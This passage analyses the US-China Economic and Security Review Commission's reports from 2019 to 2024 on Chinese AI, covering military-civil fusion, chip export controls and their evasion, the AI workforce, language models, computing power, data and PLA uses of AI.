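Kania's testimony contains much of the case that military-civil fusion worked less well than its plans implied. Xi's decision to make it a national strategy was a sign of the obstacles it was supposed to overcome. The defense industry remained inefficient and tended toward monopoly, and relatively few technology companies supplied the military. Poor coordination or corruption could waste the new money. The guidance funds were too recent to judge, but investment on that scale might distort the market. Kania also noted that Beijing had modeled much of the policy on American practice, including that of DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, and was in some respects still trying to catch up.

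Ding told the commission that earlier industrial plans had run into similar problems, including the duplication in robotics that the commission had reported in 2017. National science "megaprojects" had moved money from good laboratories to politically connected ones. Within a year of the national AI plan, 15 of China's 31 provincial-level governments had published their own plans. Their combined targets for the size of the industry were nearly three times the national goal for 2020. The state also had less control over its "national team" of AI companies than the name implies. The team's members, Baidu, Alibaba, Tencent, iFlytek and SenseTime, had substantial foreign investment and competed with one another.

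In its key finding on military-civil fusion, the commission said Beijing wanted the policy to promote innovation and growth and to make civilian technology available to the defense sector. It warned that the policy's breadth and opacity made it more likely that American academic and business partnerships would help the Chinese military. The commission did not claim in the finding that the policy was succeeding, but it also left out the evidence that the policy might not be.

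This choice is defensible because even a badly coordinated policy can harm an American partner. One laboratory can pass a useful result to the military even if the wider system works poorly. But Congress also needed to know how much the PLA was likely to gain before deciding how much scientific cooperation to give up, and the witnesses' doubts about waste and coordination bear directly on that question.

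### What the commission kept and what it added

The key finding on AI was that Chinese companies and research institutes were developing uses of AI that could undermine American economic leadership and "provide an asymmetrical advantage in warfare", as TechNode (2019) quoted it. The commission added that Chinese strategists saw AI as a way to modernize the PLA rapidly, surpass American capabilities and exploit American weaknesses. This closely follows Kania's account of Chinese ambitions. The finding keeps some of her caution by using the word "could" and attributing views to strategists, but it omits the obstacles she listed and Ding's conclusion that China was not about to overtake the United States.

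Elsewhere, the report did discuss China's weaknesses. According to TechNode, it described China as largely inferior to the United States in chipmaking and short of talent, but strong in its abundant data and rapid introduction of applications. The judgments on chips and talent agree with the testimony. The judgment on data, at least as TechNode summarized it, is closer to the popular view that Toner had disputed. The key finding describes the danger but omits the shortages of chips and experts that might delay it.

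The 2019 finding was still better supported than the commission's 2017 finding that China was "on par" with the United States. The commission now warned about what might happen rather than ranking the two countries. The warning was more consistent with the evidence but harder to test, because it had no date and no measure of success.

Some of the commission's argument predated the testimony. In her opening statement, Lee said that the technologies could give adversaries "asymmetric advantages" over superior conventional weapons, although Kania used similar language in her written testimony. Lee also warned, while discussing materials science, that China was ready to commercialize discoveries from American laboratories at the expense of American manufacturers. The commission turned this warning into a key finding on emerging technologies in general, though the AI witnesses had given it little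 support. Ding and Toner had stressed how much the United States gained from its research base and from foreigners' use of its software.

### The recommendations

Three of the commission's 2019 recommendations bore directly on AI. In one, it asked Congress to reestablish a higher education advisory board under the FBI, as Kania had suggested. University representatives would meet federal agencies twice a year to review the protection of sensitive research, share early signs of espionage and discuss training in export controls. The proposal was also consistent with Toner's advice that the government should inform researchers before it restricted them. Kania had also called for an independent review of cases in which American authorities had wrongly accused scientists, but the commission did not include this in its proposal for the board.

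The commission also wanted the National Science Foundation to study whether Chinese state-backed participants were shaping international standards for emerging technologies to favor Beijing. Toner had testified that China was working on AI standards but had so far produced mostly broad ethical principles. She proposed giving more resources to the National Institute of Standards and Technology, the American agency that develops technical standards.

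Finally, the commission proposed extending the federal research tax credit to the early deployment of products made mainly in the United States, and to some development work before commercialization. The proposal addressed what Ding called the "Valley of Death", the stage at which promising research fails to become a large-scale product. Ding had instead suggested a Defense Department loan office for risky start-ups. None of the three measures would have made it easier for foreign AI researchers to stay in the United States, the first item on Toner's list.

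## 2020 to 2023: cloud computing, chip controls and the AI workforce

The commission's annual reports for 2020 to 2023 discussed AI under technical standards, cloud computing, weapons, export controls and education, but none had a chapter on it. During those years the US government restricted sales of AI chips to China, and the American company OpenAI released ChatGPT. The commission examined the chip controls at length, but its main discussion of AI covered the technology behind ChatGPT only briefly.

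### Standards, the cloud and supply chains

USCC's *2020 Executive Summary* (2020) lists seven hearings with 62 witnesses. The hearing closest to AI, on March 13, was about Beijing's promotion of its own norms and standards abroad. One panel dealt with technology, and its testimony included J. Ray Bowen's *Beijing's Promotion of PRC Technical Standards* (2020). Technical standards are agreed specifications that let products from different makers work together.

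Facial recognition shows why standards matter for AI. Customers need common file formats and hardware to combine software and data from different brands. Axios' *China's move on face-recognition standards* (2019) warned that Beijing could present a United Nations standard as approval of how it used facial recognition. Humanitarian groups also feared that sales of surveillance systems would fund research into more of them. In 2019 the commission asked for a study of Chinese influence on standards. In 2020 it proposed a committee of political appointees from the Commerce Department and other agencies that deal with international standards, according to ASME's *U.S.-China Commission Releases 2020 Annual Report to Congress*.

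USCC's *Hearing on an Assessment of the CCP's Economic Ambitions, Plans, and Metrics of Success* (2021) included a panel on cloud computing (the rental of processing power and storage over the internet), synthetic biology and "new mobility". USCC's *The Chinese Communist Party's Economic and Technological Ambitions* (2021) covered these three subjects and digital currency. The commission found that party leaders considered technological self-sufficiency essential for both economic growth and their own political survival. In 2023 it also worried that Chinese companies could use cloud computing to rent American chips that they could not legally buy.

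In 2021, Giovanna Cinelli of George Mason University's National Security Institute told the commission that American export policy had moved from "deny and delay" to "run faster". The newer policy allowed some technology to reach China because the government expected American companies to stay several generations ahead. Jeremy Pelter, a senior Commerce Department official, indicated that his agency did not want to regulate new technologies before allied governments were ready to.

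In 2022 the commission studied Chinese cyber operations and weaknesses in American supply chains. Both affect AI, since hackers can steal research and the United States depends on foreign factories for AI chips, but neither study was mainly about AI. The commission's biggest proposal that year concerned tariffs. McMullan (2023) recalls in *Congressional Commission's Report* that the commission wanted Congress to revoke China's permanent normal trade relations, the status that lawmakers were debating when they created the commission.

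### What the chip controls restricted

On October 7, 2022, the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) restricted China's access to advanced AI chips and to the machines that make them. Until then, BIS had relied mainly on the Entity List, which names organizations that can receive American technology only with a license, which BIS normally refuses. By July 2023 the list had 611 entries in China, 525 of them added since January 2018. The new controls applied to the whole country rather than to listed organizations. BIS reasoned that advanced chips could help with many military tasks, from guiding autonomous systems to simulating weapons tests. Earlier policy had informally tried to keep Chinese chip factories two generations behind American ones, according to USCC's *Weapons, Technology, and Export Controls* (2023). BIS now wanted to hold them at their existing level.

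Companies and individuals needed a license for five kinds of activity:

- selling China the most powerful chips for training AI models and building supercomputers
- selling it certain advanced chip-making machines
- supplying advanced computing chips made abroad with American technology, or supplying chips to 28 firms that had helped the Chinese military with high-performance computing
- sending any item covered by US export rules to a Chinese factory that the seller knew was making advanced chips
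- supporting advanced chip production in China, for American citizens and residents

The rule on foreign-made chips gave the controls much of their reach. Taiwan's TSMC uses American technology in its factories, so it had to comply even when it shipped directly from Taiwan to China. The US government had already used this method to stop TSMC from making advanced chips for Huawei.

BIS set a different threshold for advanced production for each type of chip. Logic chips, which do calculations, counted as advanced at the 16- or 14-nanometer generation or finer. DRAM, a computer's working memory, counted at 18 nanometers or finer, and NAND flash, which stores data in stacked layers, counted at 128 layers or more.

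Under the 2022 rule, an AI chip needed a license if its total processing performance was at least 4,800 and it could exchange data with other chips at 600 gigabytes a second or more. Nvidia's A100 met both conditions. It could perform 624 trillion 8-bit operations a second, which gave it a total processing performance of 4,992 (624 × 8), and its connection speed met the second threshold. Nvidia then offered Chinese customers the A800, which had the same processing power but a connection speed of 400 gigabytes a second. CSIS's *Insight into the U.S. Semiconductor Export Controls Update* reports that BIS later acknowledged that chips still on sale to China could train AI models almost as well as the best available.

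BIS therefore dropped the connection test when it revised the controls on October 17, 2023. Chips designed for data centers now needed a license if they scored at least 4,800, or if they scored at least 1,600 and had a performance density of at least 5.92. The density test made it harder to replace one large chip with several small ones that each scored below 4,800. BIS also created an exception for less advanced data center chips and some powerful chips designed for other uses. CSET explains that sellers of these chips might need an expedited license or none at all, depending on the destination and buyer.

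The Bureau of Industry and Security (2023) published separate rules on advanced computing and on chip-making equipment. It tightened the limits on equipment, added companies to the Entity List and applied the rule on foreign-made chips to more countries. It did not restrict cloud providers but asked for comments on whether it should, according to *U.S. Expands October 7, 2022 Export Controls Restrictions on Advanced Computing* (2023), by the law firm Covington. *In Three New Rules, BIS Continues Efforts to Reshape Global Semiconductor Supply*, by the law firm Gibson Dunn, notes that the bureau also acknowledged a gap in its ability to regulate the training of large, general-purpose AI models.

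### How well the commission thought the controls worked

The commission published its 2023 report on November 14, four weeks after the revision of the chip controls, but its criticisms were of the 2022 version. In a key finding, USCC's *U.S.-China Bilateral and China's External Economic and Trade Relations* (2023) credits the controls with limiting China's access to parts of the chip industry that could help its military. The commission also attributed to them a 50.7 percent drop in US semiconductor exports in the first eight months of the year. This figure is weak evidence of the controls' effect on Chinese AI because it covers many kinds of chips, may partly reflect ordinary changes in demand, and leaves out chips that Chinese buyers smuggled or rented.

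A Huawei phone that went on sale in September 2023 was a better test. It contained a 7-nanometer processor from SMIC, China's leading chip foundry, two generations beyond the limit that BIS had set for Chinese factories. The commission's report was more reassuring about this achievement in its key finding on trade than in its chapter on weapons. In the key finding, the commission called it "uncertain" whether China could make such chips at scale. In the chapter, it reported that analysts increasingly agreed SMIC's yield, the share of working chips on each wafer, was better than skeptics had thought, and it cited SMIC's capacity for mass production as evidence.

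The commission relied on two specialists to explain how SMIC had done it. Dylan Patel, a semiconductor analyst, argued that most tools for making 7-nanometer and even 5-nanometer chips could plausibly also make 28-nanometer chips, which the controls allowed. A Chinese factory could therefore buy a machine for an older production line and use it on a newer one. Douglas Fuller of Copenhagen Business School had expected very low yields but changed his mind in September 2023, after industry insiders told him Chinese factories were still getting equipment.

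BIS had little capacity to catch such diversions. It issued 41,446 licenses in fiscal year 2021 and checked how buyers used the goods in 1,030 cases, or about 2.5 percent. Shell companies and resellers made the Entity List easy to evade. The commission also cited a study of 273 companies that supplied AI equipment to the PLA, only 22 of which were under US export controls or sanctions.

Chinese companies could get around the controls more simply by renting chips through the cloud. The Australian Financial Review reported in March 2023 that iFlytek, a voice recognition company on the Entity List since 2019, was training AI models on rented Nvidia chips. The commission cited this case twice.

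The commission was more optimistic about curbing smuggling. It reported that sellers in a Shenzhen electronics market were asking $17,700 for an A100, about $7,000 above Nvidia's suggested price, and that companies were using thousands of intermediaries. It still thought such practices were probably not viable in the long term, because the United States and its partners would refine the controls. The high price does show that the controls raised buyers' costs. But CSIS reported that 40,000 to 50,000 restricted chips were already in China, and smuggling was still in dispute in 2026.

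The controls also depended on other governments. The Netherlands and Japan, whose companies make essential chipmaking equipment, agreed to impose related restrictions but did not bar their citizens from helping Chinese chipmakers. BIS gave the South Korean companies Samsung and SK Hynix, which have factories in China, a one-year reprieve. Cordell Hull, a former head of export controls at the Commerce Department, called such measures a "time-limited solution" that could delay China but not stop it.

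The commission asked Congress to have its audit agency, the Government Accountability Office, evaluate the chip controls within 180 days and update the results every year. The request was a sensible response to conflicting evidence. The commission also suggested that Congress consider combining the separate licensing systems for weapons and for goods with both civilian and military uses. Roll Call's *China commission calls for stronger tech export controls* (2023) placed these proposals in the context of the Biden administration's steady tightening of technology exports.

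### Military AI in 2023

The commission found in 2023 that military-civil fusion had "made rapid progress" in AI for defense, a judgment missing from its 2019 key finding. The new evidence came mainly from military purchasing records. Most of the PLA's AI suppliers were private technology companies founded after 2010. The AI company 4Paradigm, for example, had a contract to supply software that would help battalion and company commanders make decisions. Researchers at CSET estimated in 2021 that the PLA spent at least $1.6 billion a year on AI. Their earlier study had put the upper limit for 2018 at $2.7 billion. The commission thought it "reasonable to consider" that spending had since passed the higher figure, but it offered no newer data.

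The same public purchase records showed how much the PLA depended on American companies. Nvidia, Xilinx, Intel or Microsemi designed nearly all of the 97 AI chips that CSET researchers had identified in them as of 2020. Nvidia and AMD together supplied 95 percent of the Chinese market for graphics processors, the chips developers use to train almost all AI models. The American bank Goldman Sachs also invested in 4Paradigm in 2020 and sponsored its planned stock market listing until April 2023, a month after BIS added the company to the Entity List.

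Computer vision, in which software interprets images and video, was among China's strongest fields. Researchers at Chinese institutions wrote more than a third of the world's publications on it. SenseTime trained its systems on hundreds of thousands of face scans from government surveillance, including in Xinjiang. StarSee, a smaller company, built mapping software for the PLA that could identify foreign weapons and track American naval vessels as far away as California.

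At the commission's hearing in April 2023, Allen (2023), an analyst at CSIS, said that China's military leaders considered AI-enabled warfare a revolution as important as mechanization. But like Toner in 2019, he doubted that data on civilians would help the military much, and he said that China might have no data advantage in missile targeting or drone navigation.

By 2019 China had 159 projects on autonomous underwater vehicles at more than 40 universities. The vehicles could map the seabed and watch for foreign ships, and the commission feared they would weaken the American submarine advantage near Taiwan. However, the largest could run for only 24 hours on a battery, underwater gliders had to surface to send data, and the software could not yet identify targets reliably. The commission explained these limits in the chapter but left them out of its key finding on military AI, much as it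 had left out Kania's list of obstacles in 2019.

### The AI workforce

At a hearing on February 24, 2023, the commission looked more closely at the people who would build and use Chinese AI. In *Testimony before the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission*, CSET analyst Dahlia Peterson (2023) said AI education had expanded rapidly after the 2017 national AI plan. China's Education Ministry created a standard undergraduate AI major in 2019 and approved it at 35 universities, a number that rose to 440 by 2022. Peterson also counted 36 AI colleges and 18 research institutes, together exceeding the official target of 50 centers. All seven universities with the closest ties to the defense industry offered the major.

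Peterson doubted that quality had kept up with the growth in programs. Most of the 95 institutions that added the major in 2022 were lower-tier, and some were rural vocational colleges that might lack good teachers and courses. The first students in the new major would not graduate until later that spring, so nobody could yet measure how well they performed at work.

The commission used her testimony, including her figures on unfilled jobs, in *China Educating and Training Its Next Generation Workforce* (2023). A Chinese government talent center had calculated the ratio of available workers to openings and called anything below 0.4, or four workers for every ten jobs, a critical shortage.

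| AI occupation | Workers per ten openings |
|---|---|
| Chip engineers | 3.7 |
| Machine learning engineers | 2.3 |
| Natural language engineers | 2.0 |
| Computer vision engineers | 0.9 |

The commission presented these shortages as current, but Peterson's notes show that the figures come from a report for 2019 and 2020, before anyone had graduated from the new AI major. The ratios also depend on both demand and supply, so a low ratio is poor evidence that a field is weak. Computer vision had one of the worst shortages even though Chinese companies were among the world's best at it, which suggests that a growing industry was hiring faster than universities could train people.

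More than 1.7 million students in China completed bachelor's degrees in science and engineering in 2020, compared with 437,000 in the United States. CSET researchers projected that by 2025 China would produce over 77,000 doctorates a year in science, technology, engineering and mathematics (STEM), and the United States about 40,000. But Prashant Loyalka of Stanford found that, in tests near the end of their degrees, the average American computer science student outperformed the average student at elite Chinese universities. In a separate study, he found that Chinese undergraduates' critical thinking had declined during university.

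Inequality between regions limited the supply further. By age 20, 82.3 percent of urban residents had finished senior high school, compared with 56.7 percent of rural residents. Over 60 percent of students had rural household registration, or *hukou*, which restricts access to city schools. Less than 1 percent of students from the countryside or from weak urban high schools reached a top university. The Stanford economist Scott Rozelle estimated that about 500 million people, nearly all of them poor and rural, lacked the skills for high-wage work.

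Many of the best-trained Chinese researchers also left. A 2019 study by the think tank MacroPolo found that about three-quarters of 2,800 elite Chinese AI engineers lived abroad, 85 percent of them in the United States. Peterson reported that 91 percent of top Chinese students with American doctorates in AI were still in the country five years after graduating. These figures describe decisions made before relations between the two countries worsened, and the commission acknowledged that fewer might now be staying. By one estimate, over 1,400 Chinese scientists left American universities for Chinese ones in 2021, and a survey found that the share of Chinese students who wanted to study in the United States fell from about 50 percent in 2015 to 30 percent in 2022.

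Jeffrey Ding, who had testified in 2019 and was now at George Washington University, interpreted the mixed evidence by separating a country's ability to invent technology from its ability to spread it through the economy, which he called diffusion. Using indicators from the 2020 Global Innovation Index, he calculated that China's average world rank was 13.8 for innovation but 47.2 for diffusion, a gap he called a "diffusion deficit". Some of his indicators, such as foreign funding of research, measure diffusion only indirectly, so the size of the deficit is uncertain. But a deficit is consistent with China's slow adoption of industrial software and cloud computing. The South China Morning Post's *China's unequal education system holding back its economy despite ambitions* reports Ding's conclusion that the United States would probably keep its lead in science and technology even if it changed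 nothing.

The commission accepted much of this argument, judging that uneven education could hold back the Chinese economy in the long term. Its reservation was that a small number of highly trained people could still make major advances in AI and semiconductors. Both judgments can be true because a country needs relatively few experts to develop a leading AI model but many competent engineers and managers to use it in factories and hospitals. The commission made this distinction more clearly in 2023 than in its earlier key findings on AI, and the evidence supported it.

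The commission's only recommendation in the education section was for an audit of whether American researchers had the same access to Chinese science as Chinese researchers had to American science. Peterson had suggested AI lessons in American secondary schools, national standards for AI certificates, new federal hiring criteria and more money for school programs, but the commission adopted none of these in that section.

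### Language models in the year after ChatGPT

USCC's *2023 Annual Report to Congress* (2023) came out almost a year after OpenAI released ChatGPT on November 30, 2022. The report covered subjects from Chinese propaganda to local government debt. Its main discussion of AI, in the chapter on weapons and export controls, contained one paragraph and a passing remark about large language models.

The commission observed that the Communist Party monitored language models to keep people from using them to challenge its rule. It suggested that American advances would interest the Chinese military, which might use language models to analyze data, write algorithms and spread disinformation. It also described how the technology might reach China. Chinese companies were recruiting foreign AI scientists, and as of 2020, 10 percent of the AI laboratories of Facebook, Google, IBM and Microsoft were in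 China. Microsoft, which had exclusive access to the code behind OpenAI's GPT-3, had its largest research base outside the United States in China.

The commission also warned that Chinese state hackers had targeted advances in American AI models. The footnote to this warning describes attacks on Microsoft's digital infrastructure, but these do not show that anyone stole a model.

The discussion was already dated. GPT-3 came out in 2020, and OpenAI had released the much stronger GPT-4 in March 2023. The commission named no Chinese language models in the paragraph and did not compare Chinese and American systems, although Baidu had opened its chatbot, Ernie Bot, to the public in August. This was probably because the commission was asking how American technology reached the PLA, so it discussed language models as something China might acquire from the United States rather than build for itself.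 The long production schedule of an annual report explains only part of the omission, because the same chapter covered Huawei's September phone. None of the chapter's recommendations mentioned language models. The commission took up Chinese language models and Huawei's AI chips in its 2024 report.

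## 2024: a comparison of chips, computing power, models and data

In its 2024 annual report, the commission compared American and Chinese AI in four areas: chips, computing power, models and data. The comparison takes up about 27 pages of the chapter *U.S.-China Competition in Emerging Technologies*, which also covers quantum technology, biotechnology and batteries.

The commission opened the year with a hearing on February 1, published as *Current and Emerging Technologies in U.S.-China Economic and National Security Competition* (2024). Jacob Stokes of CNAS spoke about military AI, Nathan Beauchamp-Mustafaga of the RAND Corporation about influence operations, and Ngor Luong, then at CSET, about commercial AI and its funding. No panel covered chips or cloud computing, so the commission relied mainly on news reports, think tanks and company statements for those subjects.

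Commissioner Jacob Helberg, who presided with Michael Wessel, said at the hearing that "parity means the West is losing". He argued that because China has four times the American population, equal productivity could give it four times the economic output and perhaps four times the military. This holds only if advanced technology raises productivity across the whole Chinese workforce, and the commission's 2023 findings on rural education gave reason to doubt that it would.

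### How "neck-and-neck" fits with an American lead

In a key finding, the commission called the two countries "neck-and-neck" across the technologies it compared, with the leader depending on the technology. The United States led in most components of AI. Chinese factories had 77 percent of the world's battery production capacity in 2022, compared with 6 percent for American ones, and China appeared to be an early leader in quantum communications.

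The two statements are therefore consistent, but "neck-and-neck" is little guide to AI, because the commission did not weight the technologies and a different list could have produced a different result. In 2017 it had called China "on par" in AI itself, despite much of its own evidence. In 2024 it was more specific about AI, finding that the United States led in compute, cloud and models and that each country had different advantages in data. It credited the lead in advanced chips to "the United States and like-minded countries", because Nvidia and AMD design the chips but Taiwan's TSMC makes almost all of them.

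### Chips

The Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a Washington think tank, estimated in August 2024 that Chinese companies were about five years behind the world's leaders in high-volume manufacturing of leading-edge logic chips. SMIC, a Chinese chipmaker, could already make 7-nanometer chips, but reportedly with low yields. Since the leading manufacturer is Taiwan's TSMC, the five-year estimate mostly measures China's distance from Taiwan. Chinese companies also trailed in memory chips and chipmaking equipment.

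The commission cited an Economist Intelligence Unit estimate that the Chinese state had invested more than $150 billion in semiconductors since 2014. In May 2024 the national chip fund raised another $47.5 billion, which would bring the total to $197.5 billion "if this is all new money".

Luong's testimony gives reasons to treat such totals as better evidence of Beijing's priorities than of what its chipmakers can do. Chinese officials often invest through the guidance funds that Kania had described in 2019, putting up the first 20 to 30 percent to attract private investors. But Luong told the commission that the other investors are often state-owned companies and banks. Many funds raise less than planned and leave much of the money unused, and fundraising fell 35 percent in 2022.

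Huawei's Ascend 910B was the main Chinese alternative to Nvidia's chips. A Huawei executive claimed it reached up to 80 percent of the A100's performance in training large language models and beat it by 20 percent in some other tests. Nvidia had introduced the A100 in 2020, so even by Huawei's account the 910B was years behind. CSET researchers found that the 910B series had fewer active processing cores than the original 910, probably because of poor yields or limited capacity at SMIC. Huawei said its next chip, the 910C, would be comparable to Nvidia's H100, but production was late.

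China also still depended on foreign chipmaking equipment. It imported $42.5 billion of it in 2023, almost $15 billion more than Taiwan, the second-largest importer. Domestic suppliers made only about 1 percent of its lithography tools. Many of its new factories were for "legacy" chips, the older types found in cars, appliances and weapons, and China already made 31 percent of the world's supply. The commission feared a glut that would drive foreign producers out of business, similar to the one it had described in solar power in 2017.

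The commission concluded that China was unlikely to catch up on its own in making high-end AI chips at scale, at least with current technology. But it added that national security uses probably need only a fraction of the computing equipment that the commercial market needs. Poor yields could therefore hold back Chinese cloud companies while leaving enough chips for the PLA. This is a problem for the export controls, which the Commerce Department had justified largely by the military uses of advanced chips.

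Commissioner Aaron Friedberg asked at the hearing whether controls could be limited to military AI. Stokes thought it "very hard, if not impossible" to separate military from commercial applications, especially in China. He advised the United States to restrict what it could without damaging the American companies that made its progress possible.

### Huawei's attempt to copy Nvidia's stack

Nvidia's position depends on its CUDA software as well as its chips. Companies that buy Nvidia chips train their programmers on CUDA, and programmers who know CUDA want more Nvidia chips. The commission called this a "flywheel" and explained how Huawei was trying to build its own.

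| Layer | Nvidia's stack | Huawei's stack |
|---|---|---|
| Chips | A100, H100 | Ascend 900 series |
| Software that runs the chips | CUDA | CANN |
| Framework for building models | PyTorch | MindSpore |
| Examples of models and applications | ChatGPT, Tesla's driving software | Pangu, Zidong Taichu |

Nvidia's column includes products it does not own, such as PyTorch, which is free, open-source software that works best with CUDA, and OpenAI's ChatGPT. Huawei developed MindSpore partly in case Washington blocked Chinese access to PyTorch and its main rival, Google's TensorFlow. In 2019 Helen Toner told the commission that foreign use of these frameworks strengthened American companies. Huawei's preparations show how the threat of losing access can reduce that advantage.

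Nvidia was still well ahead in software. Four million developers used its CUDA platform, which it had been developing since 2004. In July 2023, Huawei claimed 1.8 million developers for its Ascend chips and CANN software, twice as many as a year before, and said nearly half of China's large language models were trained on its system. But Chinese programmers complained of bugs in CANN, and Chinese chip start-ups such as Moore Threads still relied on CUDA.

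The commission compared this effort with Huawei's recovery in smartphones. After the United States put the company on the Entity List in 2019, Huawei lost the licensed version of Google's Android and replaced it with HarmonyOS. By 2024 HarmonyOS ran on more than 900 million devices, though Western critics had dismissed it as a copy. The example shows that a large protected market can sustain a substitute until it improves. It is less clear that the same will happen in AI, because Huawei was already a leading phone maker when the sanctions began but had to overtake an established leader in AI chips. The commission expressed a similar reservation about Huawei's continued success in 5G equipment, but not about its phones.

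### Computing power and the cloud

The commission found that the United States led in total compute but gave no American figure to compare with China's. It relied mainly on evidence about companies. OpenAI, Google and Meta were assembling tens or even hundreds of thousands of advanced Nvidia chips, which two specialists on Chinese technology, Paul Triolo and Kendra Schaefer, considered "largely out of reach" for Chinese platforms and start-ups.

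In October 2023 Chinese ministries set a target of raising the country's computing power from 197 exaflops to 300 by 2025. An exaflop is a billion billion calculations a second. The industry ministry claimed that China ranked second to the United States but gave no figure for American computing power.

The target is hard to interpret because the commission did not say what size of number the calculations use. An A100 performs 312 trillion calculations a second on 16-bit numbers but only 19.5 trillion on standard 32-bit numbers:

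- at 16 bits, 300 exaflops ÷ 312 trillion = about 960,000 A100s
- at 32 bits, 300 exaflops ÷ 19.5 trillion = about 15.4 million A100s

A national total also includes machines scattered among many data centers, whereas training a large model requires thousands of chips working closely together.

Beijing planned to connect those centers through a project called Eastern Data Western Computing. Most Chinese data centers are in the east, where electricity is expensive and the grid is strained. The project puts new centers in western regions such as Guizhou and Inner Mongolia, which have cheap energy and land. By June 2024 the government had invested about $6.2 billion, and companies and other sources had added more than $28.4 billion. However, the distance slows data transmission, and the commission noted doubts about cost and demand.

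American companies had a clearer lead in cloud computing. Amazon had 32 percent of the world market, Microsoft 23 percent and Google 12 percent, while Alibaba, Tencent and Huawei together had about 8 percent. The three Chinese companies controlled 72 percent of their protected home market and were expanding in Southeast Asia and Latin America. The commission counted 81 of their data center clusters outside China, although its figures for the individual companies add up to 83.

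Chinese companies were still getting around the export controls by renting chips through the cloud, as the commission's 2023 report had described iFlytek doing. By August 2024, Reuters had reported that Chinese state-linked organizations were using restricted chips through Amazon and other providers. The Wall Street Journal had described a company in Australia that ran H100 chips partly for Chinese customers, and one of its executives said there was demand and profit in the business.

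The commission described four partial remedies:

- The chip controls also cover Chinese companies' operations abroad, which makes it harder for them to build their own overseas data centers with American chips.
- Rules on "U.S. persons" forbid American providers from knowingly helping with certain security threats.
- American officials were pressing foreign companies, case by case, to exclude Chinese customers in return for advanced chips.
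- A proposed rule would require American cloud providers to identify and report foreign customers who train large AI models.

None of these would always stop a foreign provider from renting out American chips. The commission acknowledged that no law gave the government broad power over such access. The chapter's recommendations begin with a program to build AGI and do not include such a law.

### Models, censorship and open release

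The commission took its estimates of the gap between US and Chinese models from people in the industry. In February 2024, more than a dozen insiders and engineers told The New York Times that Chinese companies were at least a year behind in generative AI, which produces text, images or code. In April, Alibaba's chairman, Joe Tsai, said they were at least two years behind.

These were informed opinions, but other evidence in the chapter is consistent with them. By June 2024 some analysts thought Baidu's Ernie Bot and Zhipu AI's GLM-4 matched OpenAI's GPT-4 by certain measures. GPT-4 came out in March 2023, which implies a lag of about 15 months. The commission cautioned that such comparisons depend on the test. Baidu claimed in 2023 that its Ernie 3.5 model beat GPT-4 on a test of more than 13,000 multiple-choice questions in Chinese, but the model did worse on a test by American universities.

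The number of models was a poor guide to their quality. In September 2023 the brokerage CLSA put China's share of the world's large language models at 40 percent and the United States' share at 50 percent. Baidu's chief executive, Robin Li, complained in July 2024 that China had "too many" models and that they wasted scarce computing power.

The commission thought censorship might also hold Chinese developers back. China's internet regulator required companies to pass a security review and made them responsible for what their chatbots wrote. Before releasing a model, a company had to test it on 20,000 to 70,000 questions. The company also had to submit 5,000 to 10,000 questions that the model would refuse to answer, about half of them on political ideology and criticism of the Communist Party.

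Xu Chenggang, an economist at Stanford, argued that restrictions throughout a model's design would inevitably limit its ability. They add cost and delay, but the commission cited no test that measured their effect on ability. A chatbot that refuses to discuss the party's leaders may still write good computer code. Luong, who was more cautious, said at the hearing that it was too early to judge the effect on innovation. Chinese companies worried about the cost of compliance, she said, but rules could also clarify what was allowed.

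The commission described a dispute within the industry over whether models should be open or closed. Supporters of open release say it speeds up innovation, lets outsiders look for flaws and prevents a few companies from controlling the market. Supporters of closed models say a developer that keeps control can prevent abuse more easily and earn more from its work. The commission added that OpenAI could cut off Chinese users in July 2024 only because its models were closed.

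There was good evidence that open-source technology helped Chinese developers. At a conference in Shanghai that July, a dozen Chinese technologists and researchers told The New York Times that it was a key reason for their rapid progress. This does not show how much restricting it would slow them down, since they might build replacements, as Huawei was doing with software. The commission observed that the United States had no policy on the question but did not recommend one. It discussed Chinese companies' use of American models but not what would happen if Americans began to rely on Chinese ones.

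### Data and researchers

The commission was least definite about data, finding that each country had "certain advantages". It relied mainly on Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace. He thought Chinese technology companies could see more of each user's life, online and offline, and that public surveillance had helped Chinese facial recognition companies. American organizations had better-organized records, and American companies had more varied data because their users were spread around the world.

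This was closer to Toner's 2019 testimony than to the popular belief that a large population guarantees an advantage. But Sheehan's comparison dated from June 2019, before GPT-3. The commission did not compare how much good text the two countries had, though large amounts of it are more useful for training a chatbot than shopping histories and face scans. It also repeated a 2019 forecast that by 2025 China would generate 48.6 zettabytes (trillion gigabytes) of data a year and the United States 30.6, but the forecast did not estimate how much of this data would be useful for training models.

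Beijing was trying to make more of its data usable. In 2020 the State Council declared data a "factor of production", alongside land, labor, capital and technology, and in 2023 China created a National Data Administration. Local governments supervised 48 exchanges where companies could buy and sell data. The commission took this number from a Financial Times article but left out the problem reported in its headline, that companies were shunning the official exchanges.

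China's gains in skilled researchers were easier to measure. MacroPolo tracked where leading AI researchers worked:

| Group | Year | United States | China |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top 2 percent | 2019 | 65% | Less than 3% |
| Top 2 percent | 2022 | 57% | 12% |
| Top 20 percent | 2019 | 59% | 11% |
| Top 20 percent | 2022 | 42% | 28% |

The United States still led in both groups, but its lead in the larger group had shrunk from 48 percentage points to 14 in three years. Chinese researchers had published 575,258 AI articles and American researchers 359,415. The American articles had 13.3 million citations, or about 37 each, and the Chinese articles had 8.8 million, or about 15 each. Older articles have had more time to be cited, so these averages may understate recent Chinese work.

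### Military uses

The commission used a CSET study of nearly 2,000 contracts from April to November 2020 as evidence of what the PLA was buying. The researchers judged that 119 were directly related to AI. Autonomous vehicles accounted for 38 percent of these, intelligence and surveillance for 17 percent, and maintenance and logistics for 16 percent. Only five, or 4 percent, were for command and control. The commission warned that the study was dated, covered only unclassified purchases and came before ChatGPT.

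Surveillance was one of the more practical uses of AI. It can search satellite images and radio signals faster than human analysts, which could help the PLA find American forces in a war over Taiwan. Chinese writers also hoped to use it to track submarines and land-based nuclear missiles. Stokes thought this tracking was theoretical but possible in the medium term, and feared it would make both countries less sure that their nuclear weapons could survive an attack.

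Evidence of autonomous weapons was weaker. The commission described the Blowfish A2, an armed unmanned helicopter that reportedly identifies ships, vehicles and people by itself, but its sources were the manufacturer and Chinese state media. In May 2024, Chinese soldiers exercising in Cambodia showed a robot dog with a rifle on its back. The robot was a modified product of Unitree, a civilian company that says it does not sell to the PLA. Stokes had testified that none of the PLA's lethal weapons appeared to have meaningful AI-based autonomy. He expected AI to help first with ordinary work such as maintenance, logistics and training, which could still strengthen the PLA considerably.

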